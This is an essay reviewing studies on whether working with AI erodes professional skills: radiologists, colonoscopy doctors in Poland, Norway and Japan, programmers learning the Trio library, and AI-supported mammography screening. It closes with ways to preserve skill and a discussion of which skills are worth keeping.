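An experiment with radiologists supports the idea that skill helps people catch a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. Nearly all groups rated around 80% of the images correctly when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated only 20% correctly, compared with 46% for the most experienced. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real system would have.

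### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

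*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had about 28 years of experience on average. Once the centres had the system, they used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

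The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI after they had begun using it. The true fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, which was higher than on days when it was off but no better than what the same doctors had managed before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect earlier trials too. If working with AI makes doctors worse without it, a trial that compares their performance with and without AI will exaggerate how much the AI helps.

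The main weakness is that the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, mostly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

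The result also depends heavily on a few people. Among the five women in the group, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total drop. Among the 14 men, it fell by only 2.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start. Both patterns would be expected if some doctors had simply had an unusually good autumn, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres.

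The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), so any extra growths they missed were probably at an earlier stage.

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 28 years. The doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest AI may have left the doctors less motivated and focused. A lapse of attention harms a patient as much as a loss of skill, but it should be easier to reverse.

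### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial tested whether any harm from using AI lasts after doctors stop using it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp that they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

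Six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between doctors and patients, neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than before. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI but did not seem to learn anything from it.

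This doesn't contradict the Polish study directly, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied much on AI, since they did no better with it than without it. The Norwegian results are also imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

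*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese study that is closer to the Polish design. The researchers installed AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms, and doctors worked both with and without it for three years. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, and those with high detection rates at the start kept improving even when working without AI.

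But doctors might improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill. The patients in rooms with and without AI may also have differed, although the researchers had matched them statistically. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team say that unmeasured differences between patients are the more likely explanation, because these tumours averaged about two centimetres and doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. Such differences could also distort the adenoma rates.

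Together, the three studies make it unlikely that a few months of using AI ruins an experienced doctor's ability to spot abnormalities. They don't rule out that doctors who switch between working with and without AI look less carefully when it is off.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning a new skill, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost one they already had. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who regularly used the language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that printed each second as it passed while other parts of the program ran.

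Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. A randomly chosen half had an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). They had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task and everyone with it finished.

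The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone supervising AI-written code needs most. People without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
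|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

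The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. Those who had the AI write everything finished roughly five minutes faster than people without it, while those who kept asking it to fix their code lost time and learned the least.

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, as in the fractions experiment. The randomised comparison avoids this self-selection, but it covers only about an hour. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, acknowledges that the study does not show whether a quiz taken minutes later predicts long-term skill. A programmer who needed Trio every day might soon catch up. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the result at least runs against its commercial interest.

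The programmers missed a chance to learn, whereas the doctors in the Polish study, if its result holds up, lost skill or became less attentive. An employer can tell an experienced doctor who has become careless to go back to examining patients properly, but would have to teach the programmer from scratch how Trio handles errors.

### What it costs to do without AI

Keeping AI away from professionals to protect their skills can also harm the people they serve. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

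Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which came to light between screenings, were about 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Sánchez adds that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Nobody yet knows how many lives this saves, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

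The trial did not test how well the radiologists read without AI afterwards. With 44% less reading, they were also getting less practice.

In diagnosis, the gap between AI and doctors can be much wider. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study that the company published in *Science* that month. The company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The hard cases are somewhat unfair to generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist, but this concern applies less to the emergency cases.

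Doctors do not necessarily make better decisions when they can consult an AI that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those with ordinary resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was small, used an older model, and did not establish why the doctors gained so little. But much like Bainbridge's operator, a doctor who disagrees with a system that is usually right has no easy way to tell whether it is wrong this time.

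A rule that a doctor must always make the final diagnosis could therefore lead to more wrong diagnoses. The rule may still be worth having for other reasons, such as making someone accountable for mistakes, but its supporters should not assume that it makes patients safer.

### Ways to preserve skill

The oldest remedy is regular practice without the machine. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or train on simulators. Some operators seem to have wanted manual control. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the staff from switching the process to manual.

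The colonoscopy studies give little support to alternating between work with and without AI as a remedy. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. The Japanese doctors also alternated and did not get worse, so alternating is not necessarily harmful, but no study has shown that it protects anyone.

Practising on patients also puts some of them at risk. If radiologists in a screening programme like the Swedish one read a tenth of the mammograms without AI, they would find about 14 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women screened. They could instead practise on old mammograms whose outcomes are known, which would take time but put no patient at risk. Simulated practice, however, can't include faults that nobody has foreseen.

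Another remedy is for professionals to form their own judgement before they see the AI's. This gives them practice on every case and makes disagreements visible. Sánchez favours this approach but presents its benefits as a hypothesis. The approach would use up much of the time AI saves, because a radiologist would have to read every image properly first. It is also awkward in colonoscopy, where the AI marks the screen while the doctor is looking.

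Having doctors give their own answer before seeing the AI's could make some decisions worse. One explanation Goh and colleagues offered for their result is that doctors clung to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions from GPT-4. If so, answering first might strengthen that habit. A trial could settle this fairly easily by randomly varying whether doctors see the AI's answer before or after giving their own.

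Employers can also periodically test how well people work without AI. Testing does not restore a skill, but it is cheap and would show whether the other remedies are needed. Ordinary work records vary too much by chance to do this. A doctor who finds adenomas in 25% of patients over the long run could easily record anything from 17% to 33% in 100 examinations, so a fall of six points would go unnoticed. A standard set of recorded cases would detect a decline more reliably, because every doctor would review the same ones.

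Such tests need supervision. In an early pilot of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings in a second pilot reduced the share only to about 25%. They had to switch to another recruitment service and check screen recordings.

For programmers, the most promising remedy is to learn the skill properly first. An employer could ask a new programmer to do the first few tasks with an assistant that explains code but does not write it. The randomised evidence for this comes mostly from schools, where hints prevented nearly all the harm that a plain chatbot did. The results for the groups in Shen and Tamkin's study fit that pattern but can't confirm it.

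### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills are not worth keeping. Accountants used to add long columns of figures by hand, and hardly anyone regrets that they stopped. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software as a case where people moved from raw calculation to better bookkeeping and tax strategies.

That loss was harmless for several reasons. Software adds far more reliably than people do. When a figure is wrong, the books often don't balance, which reveals the mistake. An accountant who would be slow to add 200 numbers can still see that a profit of nine million dollars is wrong for a bakery. And supervising the software requires an understanding of the business, which accountants still use every day.

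By contrast, doctors still need to be able to spot adenomas themselves, at least for now. The Polish doctors did no better with AI than they had before it was introduced, and there is no equivalent of a balance sheet to reveal a missed adenoma, which may only be discovered years later as cancer. If the software became clearly better than the best doctors, they could perhaps stop maintaining this skill. They would still have to steer the camera carefully, because the AI can't mark a growth that the camera never passes.

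A programmer can probably forget how to spell Trio's commands without much harm, since the AI can supply them and a misspelt one usually produces an error at once. The ability to find out why a program gives wrong answers is worth keeping for as long as people are responsible for the code. Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction, which is partly why they left questions about writing code out of their quiz.

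Diagnosis involves skills of both kinds. If MAI-DxO does as well with real patients as with simulated ones, generalists may lose the ability to name a rare disease from a list of findings, much as people have lost the habit of adding columns of figures by hand. But in a simulated case, the findings are already there for anyone who asks. With a real patient, the machine's diagnosis will depend on whether someone notices that she winces when she sits down, or that her husband keeps answering for her.
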